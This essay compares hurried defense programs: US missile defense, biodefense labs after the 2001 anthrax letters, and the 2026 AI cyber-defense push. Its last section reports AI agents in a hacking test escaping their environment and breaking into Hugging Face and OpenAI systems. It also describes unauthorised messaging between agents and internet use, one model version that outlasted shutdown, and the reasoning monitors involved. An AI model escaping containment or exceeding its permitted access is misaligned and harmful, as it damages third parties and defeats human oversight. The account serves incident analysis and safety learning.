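The CE-II missed in its first test because workers had left out a part during assembly, but deliveries continued. In a second test that December, the target and interceptor both flew properly and the kill vehicle separated, but it missed again because part of its guidance system had failed. The agency then suspended deliveries, with ten CE-II interceptors already in their silos.

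Better inspection could deal with a missing part, but the guidance fault might have affected every CE-II. Engineers redesigned the component and flew it successfully in January 2013, without a target. Ground tests then showed that only a third of the new components were fit for use, so the engineers changed the hardware and software again. In July 2013 the older CE-I also missed, in its first intercept test in almost five years. Investigators suspected a part that both models shared. A CE-II finally hit a target in June 2014.

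GAO estimated that the agency confirmed the CE-II's design nearly seven years late and at an extra cost of more than $1 billion. Concurrency explains only part of this, since engineers in a slower program would also have had to find and fix the guidance fault, though they would have had fewer finished interceptors to repair. GAO recommended testing the CE-I again after its failure, but the Pentagon refused.

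In 2013 the defense secretary promised to increase the number of interceptors from 30 to 44 by the end of 2017. To meet that deadline, the agency put building new ones ahead of fixing those already in the silos. GAO said this increased the risk to the forces relying on the interceptors.

The agency also started designing a replacement, the Redesigned Kill Vehicle. A Pentagon review office advised it to develop several versions of the key parts until tests confirmed the main design. The agency declined because this would take longer and probably delay the first deliveries. It also chose some components with known performance risks. Defense Daily's *GAO Finds MDA Had Numerous Warnings About RKV Issues, Costs Tripled* reports that experts inside and outside the program had warned about the problems. The Pentagon cancelled the program in August 2019. The agency told GAO that it had actively managed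 the risks until it was clear the contractor could not solve the problems.

A new rocket, the Next Generation Interceptor, should make its first test flight in 2029. In 2024, GAO warned that the rocket's schedule was optimistic and again overlapped design with production, according to Defense Daily's *GAO Says NGI Plan With Overlapping Design And Production Adds Risk* (2024).

### Deterrence and improvement in service

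Supporters of early deployment can argue that even if GMD is unreliable, it might discourage an attack or make the threat of one less convincing. An enemy with only a few missiles cannot be sure that any will get through, and can expect retaliation even if they all fail. After the 2017 test, Syring called GMD a "capable, credible deterrent", according to The Washington Times.

Marc Berkowitz, an assistant secretary of defense, made a similar case for a larger system at an April 2026 hearing, transcribed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities* (2026). He added that a shield would save lives if deterrence failed. Senator Angus King asked why the country needed a shield when the threat of retaliation had been enough against the Soviet Union. Berkowitz replied that the United States now faced several nuclear-armed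 rivals with more advanced weapons. This argument is hard to settle with evidence, because deterrence depends on what an enemy believes. An enemy may also respond to a defense by building more missiles or better decoys.

There is better evidence that engineers can improve a defense after deploying it. GMD has not missed in a test since 2013, and GAO accepts that it has become more reliable. Some of the agency's other defenses have changed faster. Lieutenant General Heath Collins, the agency's director, told the senators that the agency had sent out hundreds of updates in two years. Crews sometimes changed their tactics within a day of an enemy changing its own. But those crews were defending Israel and American forces against real missiles. GMD's interceptors sit in silos, so engineers learn about them mainly from tests, and the agency ran only four intercept tests in the ten years after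 the 2013 failure.

### The danger of relying on it

An unreliable defense can still be useful if people know how unreliable it is. If they trust it too much, they may take risks they would otherwise avoid. A president might threaten or attack a nuclear-armed country, believing that GMD would stop its missiles. Officials might also neglect other ways of preventing an attack.

Simple arithmetic can lead people to make this mistake. Suppose each interceptor has a 60 percent chance of hitting a warhead and the crew fires four. The chance that at least one hits is 1 − 0.4⁴, or 97 percent. In October 2017 President Donald Trump said in a television interview that American missiles could knock out an incoming missile 97 percent of the time. No test record supports that figure for a single interceptor, but it is close to the calculated chance for four.

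The calculation assumes that the interceptors fail independently. Suppose instead that there is a 20 percent chance that all of them share a fatal fault, and that without the fault each one hits 75 percent of the time. A single interceptor still has a 60 percent chance of hitting, because 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. But the chance that at least one of four hits is only 0.8 × (1 − 0.25⁴), or about 80 percent. The warhead then has about a 20 percent chance of getting through, rather than the calculated 3 percent. Firing more interceptors with the CE-II's guidance problem, for example, would not have helped much.

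Overconfidence can make a country less safe than it would be with no defense. If the chance of an attack is *q* and the defense stops a fraction *s* of attacks, the chance of being hit falls from *q* to *q*(1 − *s*). But if leaders take more risks because they trust the defense, *q* rises. The country is worse off once attacks become more than 1/(1 − *s*) times as likely. A defense that stops 80 percent of attacks makes the country less safe only if it makes an attack more than five times as likely. If it stops only 20 percent, a 25 percent increase in the chance of an attack cancels the benefit.

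No president is known to have taken such a risk because of GMD, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation concluded from GAO's 2016 findings that no president should rely on it. According to Shephard Media's *US Missile Defense Agency told to step up its communication game*, GAO called in 2018 for the agency to better explain its systems' limitations to commanders and decision makers. The agency could have done this without delaying any interceptors.

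### Golden Dome

In 2025 Trump ordered a much larger defense, Golden Dome, against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles. The plan combines existing systems with new ones, including defenses in space. General Michael Guetlein, the program's head, told a Senate hearing that it would have an operational capability by the summer of 2028 and would cost $183 billion. *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (Novelly, 2026) reported in October 2026 that leading senators had doubts about its effectiveness and cost. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that it would cost up to $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

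Like GMD, Golden Dome has an early deadline and a director with special powers. The administration also asked for more than $17 billion outside the normal budget process. Berkowitz said this would speed up the work and keep it flexible, while King objected that it weakened congressional oversight. The Next Generation Interceptor will not be flight-tested until after the 2028 deadline.

Guetlein has tried to avoid depending on a single design, and he told the senators that he could switch to another technology if any component was late. The first large tests checked software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Starting there is sensible for a system with so many parts, but these tests are weak evidence that the weapons will hit their targets.

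The Pentagon has cut back its independent test office, DOT&E. The office never had the power to halt GMD, but it could reject test plans and report failures to Congress. In December 2024 it rejected the Missile Defense Agency's test plan for lack of resources, and the agency later received money to replace an important test ship. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered staff cuts at DOT&E. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the office's authorized civilian positions fell from 89 to 30 within a month, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The number of programs it oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year.

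The Pentagon said it was cutting redundant work that the law did not require. A letter from Senator Warren's office cited press reports that the cuts were retaliation for the testing office's decision to oversee Golden Dome. Carroll Quade, whom Hegseth put in charge of the testing office, wrote in August 2025 that the office would work out "the appropriate level of oversight" for the program, according to Breaking Defense's *Lawmakers press Pentagon on cuts to oversight of key missile defense programs* (2025).

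By August 2026 DOT&E had removed its public reports from its website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). There are good reasons to hide some of a defense's weaknesses from an enemy, but DOT&E already put the most sensitive findings in classified reports. Its public reports were one of the few ways outsiders could learn what GMD could not do. Without similar reports on Golden Dome, voters and most officials will have to judge it largely by what its managers tell them.

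## Biodefense laboratories after the 2001 anthrax letters

Work on biological defenses can be dangerous in itself because scientists often need live germs to develop vaccines, drugs and detectors, whereas a missile defense is dangerous mainly if leaders trust it too much. After someone mailed anthrax to journalists and politicians in 2001, the US government hurriedly paid for many more laboratories to do this work. The FBI later concluded that the attacker was a scientist at an existing government laboratory.

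### Where the letters came from

The letters were mailed to news organizations and two US senators in September and October 2001. Twenty-two people developed anthrax, and five died.

In February 2010 the Justice Department closed the case, concluding that Bruce Ivins had acted alone. Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, had helped develop an anthrax vaccine for soldiers. He had died of a drug overdose in July 2008, so no court tested the evidence. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) summarizes the FBI's case. Ivins controlled a flask of spores with the same genetic mutations as those in the letters, and could not adequately explain his late nights in the laboratory around the time of both mailings. He was also under pressure to help a company regain approval to make an anthrax vaccine, which he thought the Army's program needed.

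The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the scientific evidence in this case was weaker than the Justice Department claimed. The genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it, because some of the same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture. If the flask was the source, someone would still have had to grow more spores from its contents before mailing them. The review committee did not examine the detective work and took no position on Ivins's guilt.

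Even if Ivins did not send the letters, whoever did probably got the anthrax, directly or indirectly, from a research laboratory. The letters contained the Ames strain, which came from a dead cow in Texas in 1981. The Army's institute received it that year, and laboratories around the world later obtained it.

If the FBI was right, the Army's checks on its own staff failed badly. Managers at Fort Detrick asked Ivins to help analyze the letters. He received the Defense Department's highest civilian award in 2003 and passed a lie detector test. In November 2007 the Army barred him from its most secure laboratories, but at about the same time it certified him under a program meant to confirm that staff were reliable.

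### Growth without a plan

American laboratories work at four biosafety levels, and the top two count as high containment. Level 3 is for germs that can spread through the air and cause serious disease, including anthrax when the experiments are riskier. Level 4 is for deadly exotic germs such as Ebola, which scientists handle in sealed cabinets or while wearing suits with their own air supply.

After the letters, spending on new biodefense research grew to about $1 billion a year. Several federal agencies paid for laboratories, each based on its own view of what it needed. State public health departments had 69 level 3 laboratories in 2001 and 139 two years later. For most of the previous fifty years, only two organizations in the country had worked at level 4. By June 2009 there were seven level 4 laboratories, with plans for a total of 13.

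The best figures cover organizations registered with CDC to handle "select agents", the germs and toxins the government considers a severe threat to public health.

| | 2004 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations with level 3 laboratories | 150 | 242 |
| Level 3 laboratories | 415 | 1,362 |
| People cleared to handle select agents or work near them | 8,335 | 10,365 |
| CDC inspectors | 25 | 28 |
| CDC's budget for this oversight | $14.2 million | $12.1 million |

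The number of laboratories per inspector rose from about 17 to 49. The laboratory count may exaggerate the growth, since some organizations counted every room and others counted a whole suite as one. The number of cleared people rose by only 24 percent. But the table omits laboratories that did not handle select agents, and nobody knew how many existed.

GAO asked 12 federal agencies whether they tracked all the country's high-containment laboratories. None did, and nobody had worked out how many the country needed. GAO accepted that the emergency of 2001 had left no time to plan, but there was still no plan more than seven years later. GAO recommended that the White House put one body in charge of assessing the need for these laboratories and their combined risk.

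The White House's national security staff rejected the idea, saying it was "not in the best interests of U.S. national security" to use resources that way, according to GAO's follow-up report, *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013). The White House science office also denied that the growth had increased the overall risk.

GAO had the stronger argument. Suppose each laboratory has a one in 1,000 chance of a serious accident in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one accident is then 34 percent with 415 laboratories (1 − 0.999⁴¹⁵) and 74 percent with 1,362. The expected number of accidents would have stayed the same only if the average laboratory had become more than three times as safe, and nobody had the data to show that it had.

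The country also had no national standards for building these laboratories. Construction workers next to a new level 4 building at CDC cut a cable that grounded the building's electrical system. No germs escaped, but CDC discovered the damage only while investigating a power failure. Local building codes had not required anyone to check the cable.

### Live anthrax and forgotten smallpox

An infection at Texas A&M University showed how much the oversight system depended on laboratories reporting their own mistakes. In February 2006 a worker there caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, while helping with an experiment she had no specific training or clearance for. CDC inspectors made a routine visit 13 days later and noticed nothing wrong. Doctors took two months to identify the disease, and the university then did not report it, although the law required it to. A watchdog group discovered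 the case a year later from records it had requested about something else. CDC then suspended the university's work with select agents.

CDC also had serious lapses. In June 2014 its bioterrorism response laboratory was testing a faster way to detect anthrax. Staff sent samples to laboratories with weaker protections, believing they had killed the bacteria in them. Eight days later a scientist noticed bacteria growing in a test sample that should have been sterile. CDC recommended antibiotics for 81 employees, though it later decided that about half of them could not have been exposed. Nobody fell ill, and later experiments suggested that the bacteria in the samples sent out had probably been dead.

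CDC's director, Tom Frieden, testified to Congress that July (*Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident*) that the main cause was that senior staff had not reviewed and approved a written plan. A review might also have caught the mistake of using a dangerous strain when a milder one would have been enough. The same laboratory had sent out live anthrax by mistake in 2006. CDC had corrected individual faults after such incidents without dealing with the wider pattern. Frieden closed the laboratory and stopped all transfers of biological material from CDC's high-containment laboratories until each one had improved its procedures.

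On July 1, 2014, a government scientist clearing out a cold room in Bethesda, Maryland, found 327 old vials in cardboard boxes that did not belong to him. Six of the vials were labeled as smallpox. After smallpox was eradicated, the World Health Organization (WHO) had recommended keeping the virus at only two places, CDC and a Russian institute. CDC found live virus in two of the six vials and later destroyed all six while WHO officials watched.

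Several FDA laboratories shared the cold room, but nobody had fully inventoried it or was responsible for everything inside. The FDA's review (2016) found that the agency had not fully searched its laboratories in 1980, when WHO declared smallpox eradicated, or in 2003, when new rules on select agents took effect. The vials dated from about 1946 to 1964, so the rush after 2001 did not create this danger. An independent panel could not establish who had left them there, according to CIDRAP's *Panel's smallpox sample probe yields policy recommendations, lingering questions*.

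The largest lapse was at Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah. Dugway sent anthrax spores to other laboratories for developing detectors and other defenses, believing it had killed the spores with radiation. GAO's *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018) counts 575 shipments of live anthrax to 194 laboratories and contractors around the world between 2004 and 2015. The shipments ended after one recipient discovered live spores and told CDC. The Pentagon then tested 33 batches in Dugway's stock and found live anthrax in 17, according to U.S. Forces Korea's *Work Vows DoD's Live Anthrax Incident 'Will Never Happen Again'* (2015).

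As with polio vaccine in 1955, a test that found no live germs did not prove that all of them were dead, and there was no national standard for killing anthrax or checking the result. Nobody caught anthrax from the shipments, partly because they contained very few live spores. But eleven years without an infection gave people little reason to look for the fault. Army investigators could not identify a single cause but blamed senior managers for "a culture of complacency". They also said that a former commander had played down earlier incidents, according to PBS's *Safety flaws at Army lab led to mistaken shipments of live anthrax*.

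Government inspectors discovered none of these four problems. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) could not establish how many times between 2003 and 2015 scientists had made Dugway's mistake of failing to kill germs they thought were dead.

Haste is only part of the explanation. Nobody at Dugway or in the Bethesda cold room had a deadline to meet, and by 2014 the emergency was long over. The clearest effect of the rush was that the government built laboratories much faster than it expanded oversight of them, and then did not close the gap.

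### Registration, screening and a funding pause

Before 2001, federal rules covered laboratories that transferred select agents but not those that merely kept them. A 2002 law required everyone who possessed these germs to register and to report any theft, loss or release. Inspectors could arrive without warning, and CDC could stop other organizations' work with the germs by suspending their registration. Overseeing its own laboratories was more awkward, so inspectors from the Agriculture Department investigated CDC's 2014 anthrax incident. In 2017 GAO found that the select agent program still lacked independent oversight, according to The Scientist's *Security Lapses in Handling of Deadly Pathogens*.

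Britain went further, requiring a laboratory to get official consent or a license before starting work with animal pathogens or genetically modified human pathogens. Regulators also usually advised on the building during its design. This oversight made laboratories easier to track but did not prevent every accident. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped through a leaking pipe at Pirbright, a site where scientists studied the disease and a company made vaccines against it.

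Registration also cannot prevent a small theft. Laboratories cannot track bacteria the way a plant tracks plutonium by weight, because they cannot count every bacterium and bacteria multiply. The government therefore relies on screening people as well. Since 2002 the FBI has checked everyone with access to select agents for criminal convictions, links to terrorism and certain other legal grounds for denying access. The Pentagon added continuing checks on the stability and trustworthiness of its own staff.

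Screening is difficult because dangerous insiders are very rare. Even if Ivins was guilty, he was the only known case among several thousand scientists and technicians over about sixty years. Suppose one person in 10,000 is dangerous, and a test catches 90 percent of dangerous people while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the others. It would flag about 100 harmless people for each dangerous one. A federal advisory board found little evidence that reliability programs could identify insider threats, and some scientists told GAO that intrusive programs damaged morale. GAO recommended studying the programs' costs and effects before extending them, but the agencies it addressed never fully did so.

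Tighter rules can also slow the defensive work. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* (2009) warned that strict licensing and limits on construction could delay new countermeasures. But many of the missing safeguards, such as having a senior scientist read a plan or making one person responsible for a cold room, would hardly have delayed a vaccine.

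In October 2014, after that summer's accidents, the White House paused new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease in mammals. It also asked scientists who already had grants to stop voluntarily. The pause was unusual because officials acted before any of these experiments was known to have caused an outbreak. But they could withhold only federal money, so privately funded scientists could continue. The National Institutes of Health soon exempted several projects it considered important for public health.

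The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and had a panel review such projects before funding them. The panel saw only a few in its first years. In May 2024 the White House announced broader rules, to take effect a year later. Just before they did, President Donald Trump ordered a new pause on funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which gives a germ new or stronger abilities. The order allowed 120 days to write a replacement policy, but the White House missed that deadline.

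### What the laboratories delivered

Congress set aside $5.6 billion in 2004 to buy medicines and vaccines against biological and other attacks. One of the first big purchases, an $877 million order for anthrax vaccine, was canceled by the government in 2006 because VaxGen, the small company developing the vaccine, had missed a deadline for starting a human trial. Other purchases went better, and the national stockpile came to hold enough smallpox vaccine for everyone in the country, as well as anthrax vaccine, antibiotics and antitoxins.

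Most of this guards against attacks that have not happened, so its value is hard to measure. Some of it has helped against natural disease. A newer smallpox vaccine, developed with federal money, also protects against mpox, and more than a million Americans received it after an outbreak began in 2022. Supplies ran short at first because the government had let millions of earlier doses expire. Scientists at Fort Detrick helped show that a Canadian Ebola vaccine protected monkeys, and a 2015 trial in Guinea showed that it protected people. The federal office that signed many of the contracts for COVID-19 vaccines began as a biodefense program.

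### Holding the threat

Biodefense scientists, like AI developers who test models with their safeguards switched off, have to create or keep a danger in order to study it. It would be unethical to infect volunteers with anthrax to test a drug, so the FDA accepts evidence from animals, which researchers have to infect.

As with missile defense, whether biodefense work is worthwhile depends on how much it protects people and how much it raises the chance of a disaster. The possible harm also depends on the germ. Anthrax rarely passes from person to person, so an accident would probably hurt only people near the laboratory, while a new strain of flu could spread around the world. That is a good reason to restrict flu experiments more tightly than anthrax work.

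Scientists can often reduce the risk by working with something safer than the dangerous germ itself. Manufacturers make smallpox vaccine from a milder related virus, and several of the COVID-19 vaccines needed only the virus's genetic sequence. But researchers usually still need the real germ at some stage to check that the defense works against it.

Governments have argued for decades about whether to keep smallpox for research on defenses against it. In 1996 WHO recommended destroying the last official stocks by June 1999. The United States and Russia kept theirs, partly to develop better defenses, and CDC scientists used live virus to test a drug that the FDA approved in 2018. The vials in Bethesda show that destroying the official stocks might not eliminate the virus, which is a reason to have vaccines and drugs ready. But the United States now has both, so it has less to gain from keeping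 live smallpox than it did in 1999.

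## The push for AI cyber defense in 2026

An AI model that can find and repair security flaws in software can usually help someone exploit them too. As in biodefense research, people working on defense have to build and handle the thing they are worried about. In 2026 the leading AI developers came to believe that attackers would soon have such models, and hurried to get their own to defenders first.

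### Small circles and large ones

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, the model could find and exploit software flaws on its own. The company gave selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing, so they could secure their software before others had a similar tool.

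Unlike most crash programs, Glasswing gained time by delaying the public release. Anthropic chose the participants and decided how long the restriction would last. On June 9 it released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, according to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

In April, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published a plan to give advanced models to many vetted defenders under tighter controls, rather than to a small approved group, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*. Its program, Trusted Access for Cyber, offers vetted users more capable models that refuse fewer requests. The plan extended this access to all levels of American government and to smaller operators of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*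 lists keeping "visibility and control" over deployed models among its five aims.

Limiting access to a small group leaves out most hospitals and water companies, while extending it to a large group gives more people the chance to misuse or leak it. In both cases the developer did the vetting.

By late summer the two companies agreed that the threat was urgent. On August 27 they joined Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies in an open letter warning that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). In the letter, which appears in OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, the signatories asked every organization to treat security as an emergency that "takes precedence over everything except critical business operations". They also asked governments to fund defenses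 for essential services and expand access to AI tools faster, and AI companies to contribute money, training and hands-on help.

The signatories also asked organizations to check that each repair works and does not disrupt essential services, and to protect a system in some other way if they cannot patch it safely. This is sensible, because a hurried patch can take a hospital's computers offline just as an attack can. But the letter was not binding and set no dates or targets. The signatories suggested measuring progress by how many organizations were protected and how quickly they contained attacks, but they did not name anyone to collect the figures.

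### The defender's window

On September 1, OpenAI said that its next model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest risk rating in its safety rules. The company still planned to release Astra broadly but would at first limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Two days later, OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support for organizations that protect essential services, as announced in its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*.

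OpenAI explained the reasoning behind this effort in a blueprint for governments, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, on October 21. The blueprint describes a "defender's window", a short period in which AI gives defenders a "meaningful but potentially temporary advantage". This lead time lasts from the day defenders get a powerful model until attackers can use one that is about as good.

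According to OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing*, defenders have two advantages during this period. They can show an AI model their own source code, and they can use the newest models, while OpenAI expects attackers to rely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The first advantage is limited because attackers can also read open-source software, which underlies 70 to 90 percent of modern programs, according to an estimate OpenAI cites. The second lasts only while open-weight models are behind the newest ones and nobody steals a better model.

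In the blueprint, OpenAI asked governments to require AI developers, the companies that host models, and their users to secure the systems they control. It also supported stronger public institutions that could test models before release. These were proposals, while OpenAI was already running its access programs under its own vetting.

### New dates for replacing encryption

On December 2 the US government urged organizations to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the advice the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

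Part of the reason became public three days later, when Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, promptly told the US government, and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Both companies moved their target for replacing their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's new post-quantum standards. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, took this as a strong sign that no general collapse of encryption was near.

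Outsiders could check Anthropic's earlier cryptographic results more easily. In July the company described two attacks its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One greatly weakened HAWK, a new method for digital signatures. The other was a better attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can check an attack like the first by running the code for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme to see whether it recovers the keys. The second is harder to check. A computer-checked proof can help, but experts still have to confirm that it proves the right statement.

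In December the companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). So two governments know what the weaknesses are, but independent cryptographers cannot judge how soon an attacker might find them too. The secrecy is reasonable because publishing the methods would help attackers, but it forces most organizations to take the urgency on trust.

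Switching encryption in a hurry is also risky, because engineers have to change many connected systems and a mistake can cut off a service or expose its data. They can reduce the risk by using an old method and a new one together, so that an attacker has to break both. The weakness found in HAWK, which was designed for the post-quantum era, is a good reason to take this precaution, although no working product depended on HAWK.

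### A test with the safeguards off

In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI models left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Some safeguards were turned off for the test. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

OpenAI had a good reason to turn some safeguards off for the test, which was itself a safety measure. Its public products have filters that block dangerous hacking requests, and testers learn little about what a model could do if it refuses to answer. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it measures a model's full ability so that it can decide what protection the model needs before release.

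But some of the missing safeguards would have interfered little with the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a monitoring system that reads a model's written reasoning and alerts staff to signs of misconduct. The company already used it on many training runs and on most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. The system does not intervene in the model's work, so it should hardly have changed the scores. OpenAI had never extended the monitoring requirement to this kind of test, so nobody needed a waiver to leave it out. NASA made a similar mistake when it did not class the Apollo 1 rehearsal as hazardous.

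OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is probably generous, because staff had since improved the monitors using what they learned from the accident. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI's staff had already had several warnings. (An agent, in the table, is a copy of a model working through a task by itself.)

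| Date | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents were exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know how significant this was |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged activity that responders traced to the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| July 5 | Agents had taken control of an internal service, which then broke down | Staff repaired the service, and testing resumed on July 7 |
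| July 19 | Another alert showed unusual activity | Staff began stopping the tests, and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

The break-in was over by July 19. Hugging Face had discovered it, locked the agents out and, on July 16, announced it publicly. OpenAI contacted the company on July 17, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. It told Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21 that it was involved.

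Different people saw different parts of the problem, and nobody with the authority to stop the tests put them together in time. Some staff may also have come to accept odd behavior from agents in a hacking test (normalization of deviance), but there is no direct evidence of this, and no one has shown that a deadline caused the accident. The clearest sign of haste is that OpenAI restarted the tests two days after discovering a serious breach of its own systems, before its leaders understood how the agents had been cooperating.

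OpenAI took longer to shut down the whole family of models than to find the cause. It blocked the test on July 20, and by July 23 staff reported that they had shut down all work with that family. On July 25 the company stopped all training and use of the main model. On July 29 staff found another version from the same family still running and shut it down.

OpenAI hired outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, to help with the response and check its main findings. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to publish the details and provide $100 million of computing power for building defenses, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August and that other states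 asked it to preserve documents. Sabin adds that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed cases in which their models hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

Such cases may be far more common than the public record suggests. In September, Bomey and Sabin (2026) wrote in *The future is AI vs. AI* that researchers were investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents, when only dozens had been made public. Bomey and Sabin did not say how many were serious.

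### Six days on site

OpenAI also invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They took no payment. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that they spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, spoke at length with nine of its researchers and received about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning. They estimate that these records cover a little over 90 percent of what the agents did on their shared message board between July 7 and 13.

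The researchers could study little beyond that week. OpenAI limited the study to June 26 through July 13, which left out the first warnings in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also excluded how the behavior had developed in training, how well the safeguards had worked, and whether OpenAI's planned changes were adequate. The researchers therefore could not judge the decisions that matter most for comparing this accident with earlier ones, such as the advice on June 27 to let the test continue.

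The three researchers could not run the main model, which accounted for about 95 percent of the agents involved. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either. The company could also remove nonpublic information from their report, and it cut some details of how the model was trained. The three researchers were free to describe the limits of their access and point out important cuts.

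Many of the records were also too long for a person to read, so the researchers gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the break-in. It made several errors that they did not catch for some time. They did not notice it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credit OpenAI with inviting outsiders but object that the company chose the investigators and decided what they saw. The objection is fair, because METR has called for more access than it had here. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, see complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. In this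 case, the investigators had the interviews and most of the records for one week.

Still, OpenAI invited the researchers back twice and gave them a much fuller set of records for the third visit, which substantially changed their understanding of what had happened. A company that only wanted a favorable report would have had little reason to do this. The arrangement's weakness is that it depended on OpenAI's willingness.

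### What OpenAI changed

The most important change is in how staff respond to an alert. On June 27 they let a suspicious test continue. Under the new rules, staff are called in at any hour for a severe alert and are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An engineer who is unsure should now stop the test, whereas before it was easier to let it run. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, and building a way to shut tests down automatically if nobody responds.

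OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. It has put stronger barriers between risky tests and the internet, with separate layers so that a single failure should not let a model escape. It also plans to train models to stop when a task is impossible. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents stuck on those 198 did most of the damage.

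These changes slowed OpenAI down. It paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, moved staff to security and safety work, and in late August still had its largest planned training run on hold. These steps are stronger evidence of a change in priorities than a list of new rules. But the people who can stop a test still work for the company that wants the results, and OpenAI is the only source on how well the new system works.

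A dispute about another part of OpenAI makes this more important. The company's Preparedness team was responsible for judging whether a model had reached a dangerous level of ability. In August the Financial Times, citing several people familiar with the move, reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and moved senior researchers to other groups. OpenAI directly denied the report. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), an essay for ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on AI, includes both the report and the denial.

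The two sides may partly disagree about what counts as dissolving a team, since researchers can continue the same work in other groups. Neither account establishes whether the people who judge a model's danger are independent of those who want to release it, which matters more for safety. Either way, the timing was awkward, because OpenAI had just said that it could no longer rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra. According to Bilge, OpenAI's own rules call for halting development at that level. OpenAI paused some training, but less than two weeks after the essay appeared, it announced that it would release Astra.

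### Whether defenders gained

Epoch AI, a research institute, reviewed the public evidence on Anthropic's restricted model in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell whether the model was much better in practice at finding them. These findings are mixed news for Project Glasswing, because defenders have to find a flaw before they can repair it, while the ability to exploit one is more obviously useful to attackers. The evidence supports Anthropic's decision to restrict the model better than the claim that the model greatly helped defenders.

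Exploiting a flaw can still help a defender tell real problems from false alarms. In an emergency effort to secure its own systems, OpenAI had more than 250 people use its models to search more than 100 service areas for flaws. On the first day, they dealt with 53 urgent or high-priority problems. The models identified 37 percent of all reports as duplicates and reproduced 19.5 percent of the flaws in a running system. After that check, fewer than 1 percent of reports were false alarms. AI agents wrote all the repairs, people reviewed the consequential ones, and OpenAI undid about one repair in 190.

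These impressive numbers suggest that a hurried repair effort need not break much. But they come only from OpenAI, which also sells the tools. They do not show how many of the flaws an attacker could have used, or how many the staff would have found without the new models. OpenAI is also an unusually favorable case because it has its own engineers, its own code and the newest models, all of which a small water company lacks.

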